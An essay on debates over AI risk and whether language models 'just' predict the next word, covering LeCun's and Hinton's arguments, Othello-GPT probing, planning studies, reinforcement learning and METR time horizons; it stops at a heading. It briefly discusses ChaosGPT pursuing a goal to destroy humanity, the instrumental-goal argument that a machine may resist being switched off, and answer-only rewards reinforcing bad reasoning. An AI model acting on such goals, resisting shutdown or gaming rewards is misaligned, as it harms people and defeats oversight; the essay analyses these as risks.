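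In 2024 California lawmakers passed a bill aimed at future AI systems, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models, those costing more than $100 million to train, to take precautions against disasters such as mass deaths. Hinton and Bengio supported it, and LeCun opposed it, largely because he thought it would harm research and open-source AI. The bill's threshold for computing power was higher than any model then on the market was known to have used, so the stupidity of existing models would not have been an argument against it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of September. One of his stated reasons was that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the giant ones it covered, which is nearly the opposite of saying that AI is too weak to worry about.

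Bengio responded to LeCun in the Journal that he hoped LeCun was right, but didn't think competition between companies and the profit motive should be the public's only protection. He wanted governments involved.

Step 1 is also weak, because a system may need only some human abilities to do serious harm. LeCun himself views intelligence as a collection of separate skills, so by his account a machine could be useless in a kitchen and excellent at breaking into computers. Harm done through software or persuasion doesn't require a body, and by 2026 AI agents had broken into real companies' systems.

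LeCun probably made the best use of the cat comparison when he answered fears about biological and chemical weapons. He told Fridman that a list of instructions is very different from a working weapon. Fifty experienced engineers with precise instructions for a rocket engine would still blow up a dozen before one worked. A language model lacks the practical knowledge that comes from handling things, so it can't pass that knowledge on. He added that a growing number of studies had found that a model gave no real help to anyone who already had a search engine and a library.

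This argument is much better than calling the models stupid, because it names a missing ability and explains why a particular harm depends on it. But it only covers harms that depend on that ability. The studies were also limited to the models of the time. Someone who already has laboratory skills might mainly lack the knowledge that a model can supply. Meta's use of 350 testers suggests that the company didn't regard a weak model as harmless, though the testers were presumably looking for problems much smaller than extinction.

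### The wrong kind of thing to be dangerous

Andreessen's toaster and Clegg's auto-fill tool point to a more ambitious argument, one that would hold however capable AI became:

1. A machine could threaten humanity only if it wanted something.
2. A language model isn't alive and only guesses the next word, so it doesn't want anything.
3. So a language model can't threaten humanity.

The toaster comparison would be a fair answer if the worry depended on a computer coming to life. Films about AI tend to feature a machine that becomes conscious, resents its makers and decides to get rid of them, and nobody has given a good reason why a text predictor would do that.

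But step 1 is false. A heat-seeking missile isn't alive and presumably wants nothing, yet it steers towards its target and corrects its course when the target turns. A chess computer has no desire for checkmate but still plays to achieve it. Machines like these are dangerous, or just hard to beat, because they pick whichever actions lead to a particular result, and they can do that without feelings. Andreessen says AI has no goals, and he may be right if a goal has to be something the system cares about, but a system can pursue a goal in the missile's sense because somebody told it to.

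People had already tried this with a language model by the time Andreessen published. In March 2023 a developer released Auto-GPT, software that turned GPT-4 into an agent. Within weeks someone set up a version called ChaosGPT and instructed it to destroy humanity. It looked up the most powerful nuclear bomb ever tested and posted about it on Twitter, but got little further.

ChaosGPT is more or less a joke, but it is a useful example. The software had no wish to destroy anybody, yet it still worked feebly towards that goal, and it failed because it wasn't capable enough. So the argument that language models are the wrong kind of thing to fear depends on the argument that they are too weak, and it is no reassurance about stronger models.

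Step 2 also has problems. Clegg told the BBC that the models are "in effect vast textual databases". This is wrong, because a language model has only its weights and no store of documents to look things up in, although it can recite some passages it saw often in training. He was more accurate in saying that the models guess the next word. Researchers later disputed how much a system that guesses words can understand, but such a system can do harm whether or not it understands anything. For example, if it writes a command that deletes a file and the software around it runs the command, the file is deleted.

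Clegg also offered the reassurance that the models fell far short of developing any autonomy. That was a reasonable description of Llama 2 as Meta released it, since the model answered a prompt and then stopped. But autonomy depends partly on the software around the model, and anyone who downloaded Llama 2 could add that software. It is cheap to make, and Meta was already giving away the model, which is the expensive part.

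### Nobody can make safe what nobody has designed

The jet engine is LeCun's own comparison, and it is a more interesting one than the toaster. In Paris in June 2023 he said that human-level AI was in the same position as the turbojet in 1930, when nobody had invented it yet. He returned to it with Fridman the following March and added a history of how jet engines became safe. Put together, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

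1. Engineers make a machine safe by improving its design.
2. Nobody has designed human-level AI yet.
3. So nobody can make it safe yet.
4. Once there is a design, engineers will make it safe as they improve it, as they did with jet engines.
5. So there is no need to worry now.

The year he picked weakens his comparison, because Frank Whittle, a young Royal Air Force officer, applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930 and had an engine running by 1937. This objection is pedantic, but it bears on step 3. An engineer reading Whittle's patent in 1930 couldn't have certified the engine as safe, but could have asked whether any metal would survive the heat at that speed, and what would happen to people nearby if a blade came off. Engineers can start work on good safety questions like these well before the machine is finished.

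LeCun does the same thing for AI. He told Fridman that future systems should find their answers by optimising an explicit objective, and that engineers can write guardrails into that objective, such as obeying humans unless that means hurting other humans. This is safety work on a machine that doesn't exist, which according to step 3 nobody can do. The work may prove useless if the eventual design is different, and that is a fair reason not to do too much of it too early. But Leike could have said the same about his own team's work, and LeCun's objection to that work also applies to his own proposal.

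He seems to object more to the idea of safety as a separate activity. He told Fridman that neither General Electric nor the French manufacturer Snecma had a separate group specialising in turbojet safety, because the entire design is about safety and a better engine is a safer one. In his view, AI won't need special provisions either, because developers will want it to be useful and controllable.

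That leaves out much of the history. Government regulators have to certify each new type of engine, and in one of the tests the manufacturer deliberately breaks off a fan blade at full speed to check that the casing contains it. Aviation also learned a lot from crashes. The comparison therefore supports independent testing and regulation at least as well as it supports trusting the developers. LeCun could reply that regulators test finished engines and don't interfere with research, whereas he was objecting to proposals to keep AI research "under lock and key". That distinction is sensible, but it is harder to apply to a model that a company can release to millions of people the day after it finishes training.

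OpenAI offers a small test of the idea that safety needs no separate group, because it folded Leike's team into its broader research, roughly as LeCun's comparison implies it should. Leike left because he thought the company was already putting products ahead of safety. An engine maker that neglects safety soon loses customers, so its commercial interest and passengers' safety mostly align. An AI company, though, can sell many subscriptions to a system that is useful today even if nobody knows how to control it once it becomes ten times more capable.

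The two technologies differ most in what happens after a failure. When a jet engine fails, the manufacturer studies the wreckage and improves the next one. People who worry about existential risk fear a failure that leaves nobody able to improve anything. LeCun knows about this worry, and told Fridman it was "ridiculous" to think that if we get it slightly wrong, we'll die. He expects early failures to be small because early systems will be weak. In his view, engineers will build something about as smart as a cat or a parrot, add guardrails, see what goes wrong, and then gradually build smarter systems.

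In this argument, cat-level AI is the harmless stage at which developers can practise. The plan is good if AI passes through such a stage, but it may never do so if intelligence is a collection of skills, as LeCun says it is. AI could become better than nearly all humans at programming while still being worse than a cat at getting onto a shelf. Developers would then be practising on a system that already surpassed them in some skills, and they might take its incompetence in others as a sign that they still had time.

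### Reasons that don't depend on a comparison

LeCun also has reasons not to fear AI that would apply even to machines much smarter than people. These reasons deserve more attention than the cat comparison gets, because he expects such machines to exist.

His favourite argument is that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. He told Fridman that this desire "has to be hardwired into an intelligent system". Evolution hardwired it into humans, baboons, chimpanzees and wolves, which are social species whose members compete for status. Orangutans, he said, are almost as smart as we are, but they live mostly alone and don't have it. He argued that nobody needs to give an AI that drive, and that developers have every incentive to make it submissive.

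This works well against the fear that any sufficiently clever machine will want to rule us, but much less well against the argument from instrumental goals, which von Wendt thought Bengio and Tegmark should have raised from the start. An instrumental goal is something you pursue because it helps you get something else. A machine with almost any task will do it better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off, so it may resist being switched off even if it doesn't care about status.

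The guardrails are meant to deal with this. If obeying humans is part of the objective, a machine that resists the off switch is failing at its own task. Fridman remarked that he had heard these two rules before, and LeCun agreed that it might have been in a book. They closely resemble Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which go wrong in many of his stories. Somebody has to define "hurting" so that a surgeon's robot can make an incision but a con man's can't empty a bank account. LeCun admits that this is hard, that there will be no mathematical proof of safety, and that some guardrails will fail and need correcting. The question is again whether the early failures will be small enough to correct.

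LeCun also expects well-behaved AI to protect us from badly behaved AI. When Fridman asked him about a system that could persuade anyone of anything, he answered that it would never reach you, because it would have to get past your own AI assistant, which would be at least as smart and would treat it like spam. This partly explains why he cares so much about open-source AI, since the defence works only if everyone has a good assistant. The defence also requires engineers to know how to make an assistant that stays on your side, which is the problem Leike's team was working on.

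Deciding not to build a machine that turns out to be unsafe only works if people notice the danger in time and every company then stops. Altman said in early 2023 that the bad outcome was "lights-out for all of us", and OpenAI carried on building. He may have judged the risk worth taking, but his example gives little reason to expect that companies will stop when they get worried.

None of these reasons is silly, and together they might justify thinking that a catastrophe is unlikely, but LeCun went much further. According to von Wendt, he compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping us out. Tegmark put the asteroid risk at one in 100 million and the AI risk above 10%, which is at least ten million times higher. To accept an estimate as low as LeCun's, you have to be almost perfectly certain that guardrails will work, even though nobody has yet built them or designed the machines they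 would control.

LeCun's reasons also apply less well to language models than to the machines he hopes will replace them. When Fridman raised the dangers of AI, LeCun brought up the complaint that language models aren't controllable and agreed with it. The guardrails he proposes are for a different design, in which the system works out its answer by satisfying an objective. In 2024 the industry was spending its money on language models, and his reassurance about those relied much more on the claim that they were only predicting the next word and would never amount to much.

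## 2023 to 2026: is a language model "just" predicting the next word?

Clegg and LeCun were right that a language model predicts the next word, but their reassurance depended on words such as "just" and "only", which imply that nothing else of interest happens inside the model. Researchers can partly check this by examining the numbers a model computes to produce each word.

### What a really good autocomplete would need

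Hinton gave the best-known reply to "glorified autocomplete" in a November 2023 New Yorker profile. He argued that training a network to predict the next word very well forces it to understand, because "if you want to be really good, you have to understand what's being said."

ChatGPT's explanation of a joke had helped to convince Hinton. He had answered an interview request from Fox News with "Fox News is an oxy moron", and he asked ChatGPT to explain the joke. ChatGPT's first answer was that the line implied Fox News was fake news. When Hinton pointed out the space before "moron", its next answer was that he was comparing the channel to OxyContin, an addictive drug.

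The old autocomplete, which Hinton illustrates in R&D World with "fish and chips", works from word counts. Hinton is talking about language models, which turn each word into a set of numerical features and compute how the features of all the words in the text affect one another. They can therefore give sensible odds for the next word of a sentence that nobody has written.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had made much the same argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023. "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it, he said. What people write depends on what they think, feel and do, so training a network to predict their writing pushes it to learn something about all three. He has also used the example of a detective novel that reveals the murderer's name on the last page. To predict that name reliably, you would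 need to have followed the plot.

He went further with Patel and argued that such a system might outdo the people it learned from. He said you could ask it what someone with far more insight than any real person would do, and it might extrapolate an answer.

The weak point in Hinton's argument is his claim that understanding is "the only way" to predict well. You could also guess the murderer because it is usually the charming character, or because online reviews give away the ending. Gelman (2023), in *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"*, makes this objection from his own experience as a statistician. He often does something like autocomplete in research meetings, when a colleague's problem reminds him of an old one and he says something useful without thinking very hard. Sometimes he has to stop and work the problem out properly, which feels quite different.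 He thinks Hinton was wrong about people more than about chatbots, because people can do a lot through fluent association with only shallow understanding.

A commenter under Gelman's post reversed the argument. If you assume that ChatGPT doesn't understand anything, then its excellent predictions prove that prediction doesn't require understanding. Hinton and the commenter both assume the point in dispute.

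Real models are also far from perfect predictors. Training lowers a model's average loss, and a shortcut that works on nine sentences in ten will lower it a lot. Hinton and Sutskever give a good reason to expect that a network that predicts well models some of the world, but we can't tell from their argument which parts a particular network has modelled and where it relies on shortcuts.

### Hammers and strings

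Many people who say a language model "just" predicts the next word think this description settles what the model can do, so they see no need to look inside it. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) call this the redescription fallacy, which is concluding that a system lacks an ability because its workings can also be described in simpler, lower-level terms. A piano produces harmony even though it can be described as hammers striking strings, and a person can do algebra even though the brain can be described as cells firing.

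A low-level description of a system is sometimes enough to show that it can't do a task. A program that picks each word by counting which words have followed the previous one can't tell that somebody opened a bracket forty words ago and never closed it, because it only looks one word back. Millière and Buckner accept arguments like this, which come with evidence that a system of the kind described can't do the task. "Next-token prediction" doesn't provide that evidence. It describes the network's input and output and how developers score the result, but not what the network computes in between.

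Predicting the next word involves different kinds of task. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues point out in *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) that continuing "2 + 2 =" is arithmetic, and that completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is logic. A large enough body of training text contains many problems of both kinds. A network may fail to learn how to solve them, but the training task doesn't prevent it from learning.

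Spotting the fallacy doesn't prove that a language model can reason. Good conversation doesn't prove it either. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses well without thinking, because it stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation. Millière and Buckner therefore want evidence about what trained networks do internally, and by 2022 researchers had begun to produce some.

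### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 by 8 board. You place a disc so that it traps some of your opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. A move that traps nothing is illegal. To work out which moves are legal, you need to know where every disc is and its current colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves from 20 million games of Othello, played with random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 "words", such as C4 and H6, one for each square where a player can put a disc. The lists didn't include the board, the discs' colours or the rules, and didn't state that C4 is next to C5. The model learned to predict the next move.

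Before training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 93.29% of the time, compared with 0.01% afterwards. To test whether it had memorised the games, the researchers trained another copy on 20 million games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves, and therefore a quarter of all possible games. That copy's top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen.

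They then looked for a representation of the board inside the network. They used a probe, a small separate program that learns to guess some fact from the numbers inside a network, in this case whether a given square is black, white or empty. At the best layer of the network, the probe got only 1.7% of squares wrong. On a network with random weights it got about 26% wrong, so most of that information came from training.

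A probe might still find information that the network never uses. To check, Li and colleagues edited the board. Partway through a calculation they changed the internal numbers until the probe reported, say, a black disc on a square that had held a white one, and then they let the network finish. If the network relies on this internal board, its predictions should now fit the edited position. They did so almost perfectly:

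| Positions tested | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 that can arise in a real game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 that can't arise in any legal game | 2.59 | 0.06 |

An error is a move that is legal on the edited board but that the network missed, or one that is illegal on that board but that the network included. The result in the bottom row is more impressive because the network can't have memorised what to do in positions that never occur.

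In the original study, simpler probes got a surprising number of squares wrong, more than 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains why. Those probes were trained to tell black discs from white ones, but the network represents discs as "mine" or "yours" from the current player's point of view. With those categories, simple probes work well, and simple arithmetic on the network's internal numbers is enough to change its predictions. No programmer chose this representation, which suits the game because the rules are the same for both players.

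In the second part of their survey, Millière and Buckner take the edits as confirming that the internal board helps cause the model's predictions. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven different language models on the game and found a similar board in all of them, with accuracy of up to 99%.

In their 2021 paper on stochastic parrots, Bender and colleagues said that a language model's text isn't grounded in "any model of the world". Othello-GPT is a counterexample if a 64-square board counts as a world. Its internal representation of the board even fits LeCun's definition of a world model fairly well, since the network updates it with each move.

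But Othello is a very favourable case. The list of moves determines the position exactly, and there is hardly any way to predict legal moves well without tracking the position. The researchers also had an unlimited supply of games. When they trained the same network on only about 140,000 real championship games, it predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time, and the best probe got 9.4% of squares wrong. Ordinary text is much messier, and no one has an endless supply of it on every subject.

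Other researchers have found models with an incoherent picture of the world. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained one on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi journeys. It gave valid directions nearly every time, but the street map implied by its answers included roads that don't exist, some of them passing over other roads. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets and made it find detours, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%, a weakness that tests on ordinary journeys would not have revealed.

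### Choosing the rhyme first

Researchers built Othello-GPT as a toy model to study. In March 2025 Anthropic published a study of one of its commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. One test looked at whether the model plans ahead when it writes verse. The researchers gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "a starving rabbit".

The researchers had expected the model to write the second line word by word and worry about the rhyme only at the end. Instead, they found activity representing "rabbit" before the model had written the first word of that line. They tested this by editing the model's internal state, as the Othello researchers had. When they removed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they put in "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

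The model still produced one token at a time, but when it computed the first word of the line, it already represented a target word several words ahead, and the words in between led up to it. People who call a model autocomplete usually mean that it doesn't plan ahead in this way.

Anthropic's researchers also found some evidence that favours the sceptics. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of it estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit exactly. But when they asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn at school. It had presumably learned the explanation from human writing and the method from practice. So a model may be imitating people when it explains its reasoning, even if the reasoning itself is not imitation. The researchers also say that their tools capture only a fraction of what the model computes, even on short prompts.

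Three studies from 2026 examined how common this sort of planning is, and it seems to depend heavily on the model. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked at Qwen-3, a family of Chinese models, in sizes from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. One test used the choice between "a" and "an". To correctly write "an" before "accountant", the model has to have already settled on "accountant". They found internal features for the planned word that caused the model to write "an", and the larger models did this better. With rhyming couplets, though, even the large models seldom planned far ahead.

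*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested models from three families at more than ten sizes. At the end of a couplet's first line, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme in all three families, and more clearly in the bigger models. But changing that information affected the rhyme in only one model, Google's Gemma-3-27B, so the probe results alone would have overstated how common planning was. The other models kept referring back to the rhyming word in the first line, a much shallower method that is quite close to what Anthropic's researchers had expected from Claude.

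*What's the plan?* (2026) finds signs of planning even in the smallest models it covers. Its disagreement with Ma and Rui is partly about what counts as planning. Changing the internal state at the last word of the first line altered the rhyme in every model, and the paper treats this as manipulating a plan. Ma and Rui would say that a model that keeps looking back at that word has a reminder of the rhyme and hasn't necessarily picked a rhyming word. Making the change at the line break instead worked reliably only in some models, including Claude Haiku and Gemma-3-27B.

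Experiments have found at least two models planning more than one word ahead, so it is false that language models never do this, but two models are too few to show that language models in general plan their sentences. These experiments also concern only planning that a model does silently. A reasoning model can list possible rhymes in its written working before it starts the poem, and that planning is visible without a probe.

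### Paying for the right answer

Othello-GPT was trained to predict moves that somebody might play, regardless of whether they were good. To train a model to win, you would have it play games and reward it for winning. Reinforcement learning similarly rewards a language model for results, which is the best reason to stop saying that such a model only imitates text.

Suppose the problem is "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by neither 2 nor 3?" There are 50 multiples of 2 and 33 multiples of 3, and subtracting both from 100 leaves 17. But that subtracts the 16 multiples of 6 twice, so you have to add them back once, and the correct answer is 33.

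A developer has the model attempt the problem eight times. Each attempt comes out differently because the model draws its tokens at random. A simple program ignores the working, checks the final number and gives a reward of 1 if it is 33 and 0 if it isn't. In one common version of the method, the training algorithm then works out a push for each attempt:

push = the attempt's reward − the average reward of all eight

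With invented results, it might go like this:

| What the model wrote | Attempts | Answer | Reward | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracted 50 and 33, then stopped | 5 | 17 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Had the right idea but slipped in the arithmetic | 1 | 34 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Subtracted both, noticed the overlap and added back 16 | 1 | 33 | 1 | +0.75 |
| Counted the multiples of 3 and gave that as the answer | 1 | 33 | 1 | +0.75 |

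Two of the eight attempts were right, so the average score is 0.25. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make every token in the successful attempts more likely and every token in the failures less likely, in proportion to how far each attempt's score is from the average. Developers repeat this over a huge number of problems.

Here, unlike in pretraining, the model has no true next token to match. It can write anything on the way to 33, including text that rarely appears in textbooks, such as a note halfway through that it has counted the sixes twice. If that habit leads to more right answers, training strengthens it, however rare it is in human writing.

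*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes how developers build up to this. They often begin by training the model to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. Next, they train a second model to predict people's ratings, so that it can reward the first model automatically. At that stage the model learns from text it wrote itself, but the rewards still depend on human taste. Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that AI systems were already producing most of the data for this stage. When mathematics or code is checked automatically, the reward no longer depends on whether anybody likes the answer.

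Writing out intermediate steps also makes the model more powerful. Kempt and Lavie cite a mathematical result that a network that does this can solve a larger class of problems than one that has to answer in a single step. Each new token depends on all the text before it, so generating one token at a time lets the model use its earlier results, as a person uses scratch paper.

The attempt in the bottom row of the table answered a different question but happened to get the same number, so it received as much reward as the correct solution. Checking only the answer can reward bad reasoning as well as good. Training on a wide range of problems should weed out most of this, since bad reasoning rarely keeps producing right answers, but it will still reinforce a trick that works often enough.

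Reinforcement learning depends on what the model learned earlier. If all eight attempts are wrong, the average reward is 0, every push is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. It has to produce a right answer at least occasionally before training can make right answers more common. Much of what reinforcement learning builds on therefore still comes from predicting text, so the autocomplete description remains partly true even for the newest systems.

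Kempt and Lavie think that "stochastic parrot" was a fair label for early language models but that people should now drop it for reasoning models. They still consider the models' reasoning brittle and lacking in common sense, but they worry that people who think of these systems as parrots may underestimate them, be more exposed to their risks and see less need to regulate them. Bender and her colleagues intended nearly the opposite effect when they coined the term.

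### The best case for "just"

Much of the strongest case against attributing understanding to language models is about meaning, and doesn't depend on the models performing badly. In 2020 Bender and Alexander Koller, another linguist, asked readers to imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at finding patterns, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. Small talk goes well. Then the islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks what she can do with a couple of sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick and has no useful advice to give her.

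Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on the form of language, the words themselves, can't learn its meaning, which connects the words to things outside language and to what the speaker wants to get across. A reply from the following year, *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021), concedes that a model trained purely on text couldn't recognise a real bear or do anything with a stick. But it argues that "understanding" isn't a single thing, and that a model could in principle master *language* about as well as a person does.

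The bear is a weaker example than it was in 2020, because any current chatbot will give you reasonable advice about bears. Chatbots learn from a great deal of writing about bear attacks, while the octopus had only two people's chat to learn from. But the argument about meaning doesn't depend on the octopus giving bad advice. You could apply it to Othello-GPT, whose internal board matches a real Othello board square for square. The network has had no contact with a real disc, and the researchers were the ones who knew what to compare its numbers with. Bender could say that the board is a pattern in the moves and that we still supply the meaning.

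I don't think the experiments can refute that, but the internal board lets the network find legal moves in positions that no game contains, whether or not it is "about" a board in Bender's sense. If her argument works, it limits what we should say the network means much more than it limits what the network can do.

Bender also answers the comparison with the brain. She points out that people have always described the brain in terms of the latest machinery. Descartes compared it to hydraulics, later writers to telephone wiring, and the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer to a piano. In her view, assuming that brains process information as computers do is a habit of our own time. She is right that "brains are just cells firing" doesn't prove that brains and language models are alike. But Millière and Buckner only need the brain to show that a dull description can be true of something that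 thinks, which holds however brains work.

Her more practical complaint is that companies infer general abilities from a limited set of tests, without a theory of how the system gets its results. The Othello experiments show how that network gets its results, so her complaint doesn't apply to it. Nobody has explained in that much detail how a large model solves a hard mathematics problem, so her complaint still applies to most abilities.

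Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, made a milder case in 2022. His main advice was that people should keep reminding themselves how a language model works before they say that it "knows" or "believes" something. Given the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was", a model continues with "Neil Armstrong". Given a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed, it continues with "the Shire". The basic model produces both answers in exactly the same way, although one is about history and the other is about a novel. Shanahan's advice is good, and it is compatible with everything that researchers have since found inside the models.

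Grzankowski and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, examine two common ways of explaining away a model's apparent mind. One is to point to its failures. If a student does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, you would suspect she had memorised the answers. The same reasoning is fair for a language model, but a failure can have other causes. Models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry" largely because they read tokens rather than individual letters.

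They also discuss an old riddle about a surgeon who can't operate on a boy because "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Some models kept giving that answer even when the question had been changed so that the mother was dead. This looks like regurgitation, but many people, asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, answer "two" without noticing that it should be Noah, and we don't conclude that they can't reason. Still, enough failures of this sort add up to evidence, and Sutskever admitted to Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people.

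The other way is to point to how the model works or where it came from, as people do when they call it autocomplete. Grzankowski and colleagues say that this succeeds only if the simple explanation competes with the mental one and is better, and usually neither is true. You can explain everything a person does as matter in motion, but this won't help you predict whether she can solve a crossword. "It predicts the next token" doesn't help either, because it is true both of a model that gets a sum right and of one that gets it wrong.

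They think the argument still holds in one important case, a model's reports of its own experiences. The training text is full of people saying that they are sad or in pain, so a model trained on it would produce such sentences whether or not it felt anything. The same isn't true of arithmetic, because a model can't reliably get new sums right unless something in it works them out.

### Understanding and consciousness

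Whether a language model understands something depends a good deal on what understanding requires. Othello-GPT understands Othello if that means keeping track of the position and using it to find legal moves, but not if it requires some contact with discs and boards. Grzankowski and colleagues are willing to attribute beliefs and desires to language models in a thin sense, where a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the right part in producing behaviour. They are much more cautious about attributing consciousness, meaning that it feels like something to be the system.

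Hinton is less cautious, but his view depends on how he defines feelings. He told the New Yorker about a robot he saw in 1973 that was supposed to assemble a toy car from blocks. It couldn't recognise the blocks in a pile, so it bashed the pile and scattered them across the table. Hinton says the robot was frustrated, because he thinks talk of feelings describes what we are inclined to do. By that definition, a very simple machine can have feelings, and presumably a language model can too. Most people mean something more by "frustrated", which experiments with probes and edited game boards can't detect.

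## 2023 to 2026: LeCun's arguments that language models must hit a limit

LeCun also has technical reasons for thinking that language models will hit a limit. The best known is a formula from his July 2023 keynote at MIT, which a listener's notes, *Objective-Driven AI*, record as

P(n) = (1 − e)^n

where n is the number of tokens in an answer, e is the chance that any one token is wrong, and P(n) is the chance that the whole answer is right. According to the notes, LeCun concluded that language models "can not be fixed to become factual".

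### Errors that pile up

If each token has a 1% chance of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, the model gets through one token safely 99% of the time and two tokens 98% of the time, and the odds keep falling with each further token. The right-hand column below shows the odds if the model catches and repairs 99 of every 100 errors, which cuts the chance of an irrecoverable one to 0.01% per token.

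| Length of answer | Chance it is right, no repair | Chance it is right, 99 in 100 errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 90% | 99.9% |
| 100 tokens | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.004% | 90% |
| 10,000 tokens | practically zero | 37% |
| 100,000 tokens | practically zero | 0.005% |

The arithmetic is correct, but the middle column depends on two assumptions. The first is that errors are independent, so each token has the same chance of being wrong whatever came before it. LeCun acknowledged to Fridman in March 2024 that this is a very strong assumption. The second is that the model never corrects its mistakes.

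The value of e should also include only fatal errors, meaning those that can ruin the answer, such as a wrong digit in the middle of a long sum. Most odd word choices, such as "big" in place of "large", do no harm because a sentence usually has many acceptable continuations. Nobody has measured how common fatal errors are.

LeCun's assumption that language models can't repair their own mistakes was reasonable in 2023. That October, researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois reported that GPT-4 did slightly worse on school mathematics problems after it reviewed its own answers without outside help. It changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

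Reasoning models changed this. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct final answers and for laying out its working in the required format. During training the model began to stop partway through a solution, write that something looked wrong, and try another approach. DeepSeek hadn't given it examples of this to imitate. The model's score on a hard school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

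In *Ask HN*, vessenes asked users of the programmers' forum Hacker News what they thought of LeCun's position. One replied that when told that answer A is wrong, chatbots switch to answer B, then return to A when told that B is wrong too. The same user thought DeepSeek's visible reasoning did this at greater length.

LeCun could also point out that the right-hand column collapses too, only a hundred times later. That is true if the model has just one chance to catch each error, but it has more chances if it can check its work in stages. If the error rate is the original 1%, a 1,000-token job could be split into ten stages of 100 tokens, each ending with a reliable test, as a programmer might do. Each attempt at a stage succeeds 37% of the time, so at least one of ten attempts succeeds about 99% of the time. The model then completes all ten stages about 90% of the time, compared with 0.004%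 if it goes straight through. This takes more computing, with an average of roughly 2.7 attempts per stage.

The formula therefore shows only that long answers fail if the rate of fatal errors stays fixed. To conclude that language models must hit a limit, LeCun also needs a reason to think that developers can't keep lowering that rate.

### How long a task can an AI agent finish?

The best-known evidence on this comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in hours of human work, that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts.

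To calculate the time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. It then runs the agent on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR stresses in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

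| Model | Released | Length of task, in human working time |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The two Claude figures come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low. The last row comes from METR's November update, as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months.

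If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew about 22-fold in 17 months. Under LeCun's formula, this means the rate of fatal errors per hour of human-equivalent work fell by a factor of about 22. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the earlier part of this trend mainly to greater reliability and "ability to adapt to mistakes". The formula doesn't account for models correcting their mistakes.

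A more extreme example comes from *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), in which the newsletter Latent.Space, which had early access to the model, reports that it stays coherent over billions of tokens in a single run. Under LeCun's formula, a run of one billion tokens has at least a 50% chance of success only if the model makes no more than one fatal error per 1.4 billion tokens. The newsletter's report is an impression, not a measurement, and staying coherent is easier than being right. But a process that drifted off course exponentially, as LeCun described, would have turned into gibberish long before reaching billions of tokens.

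METR's results are also evidence against the assumption that errors are independent. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, all six would have agreed on only about 3% of the tasks. So GPT-5 usually failed because it couldn't do something the task required, and much less often because it sampled a bad token by chance.

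This pattern, in which a model always passes some two-hour tasks and always fails others, better fits a different argument of LeCun's. He told Manyika that developers pay experts to write answers to common questions, but training always misses "a long tail" of others. A system that seemed amazingly smart suddenly "looks totally stupid" when asked one of those. That tail keeps getting shorter, at least in software, which is a problem for his argument.

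### How far to trust the measure

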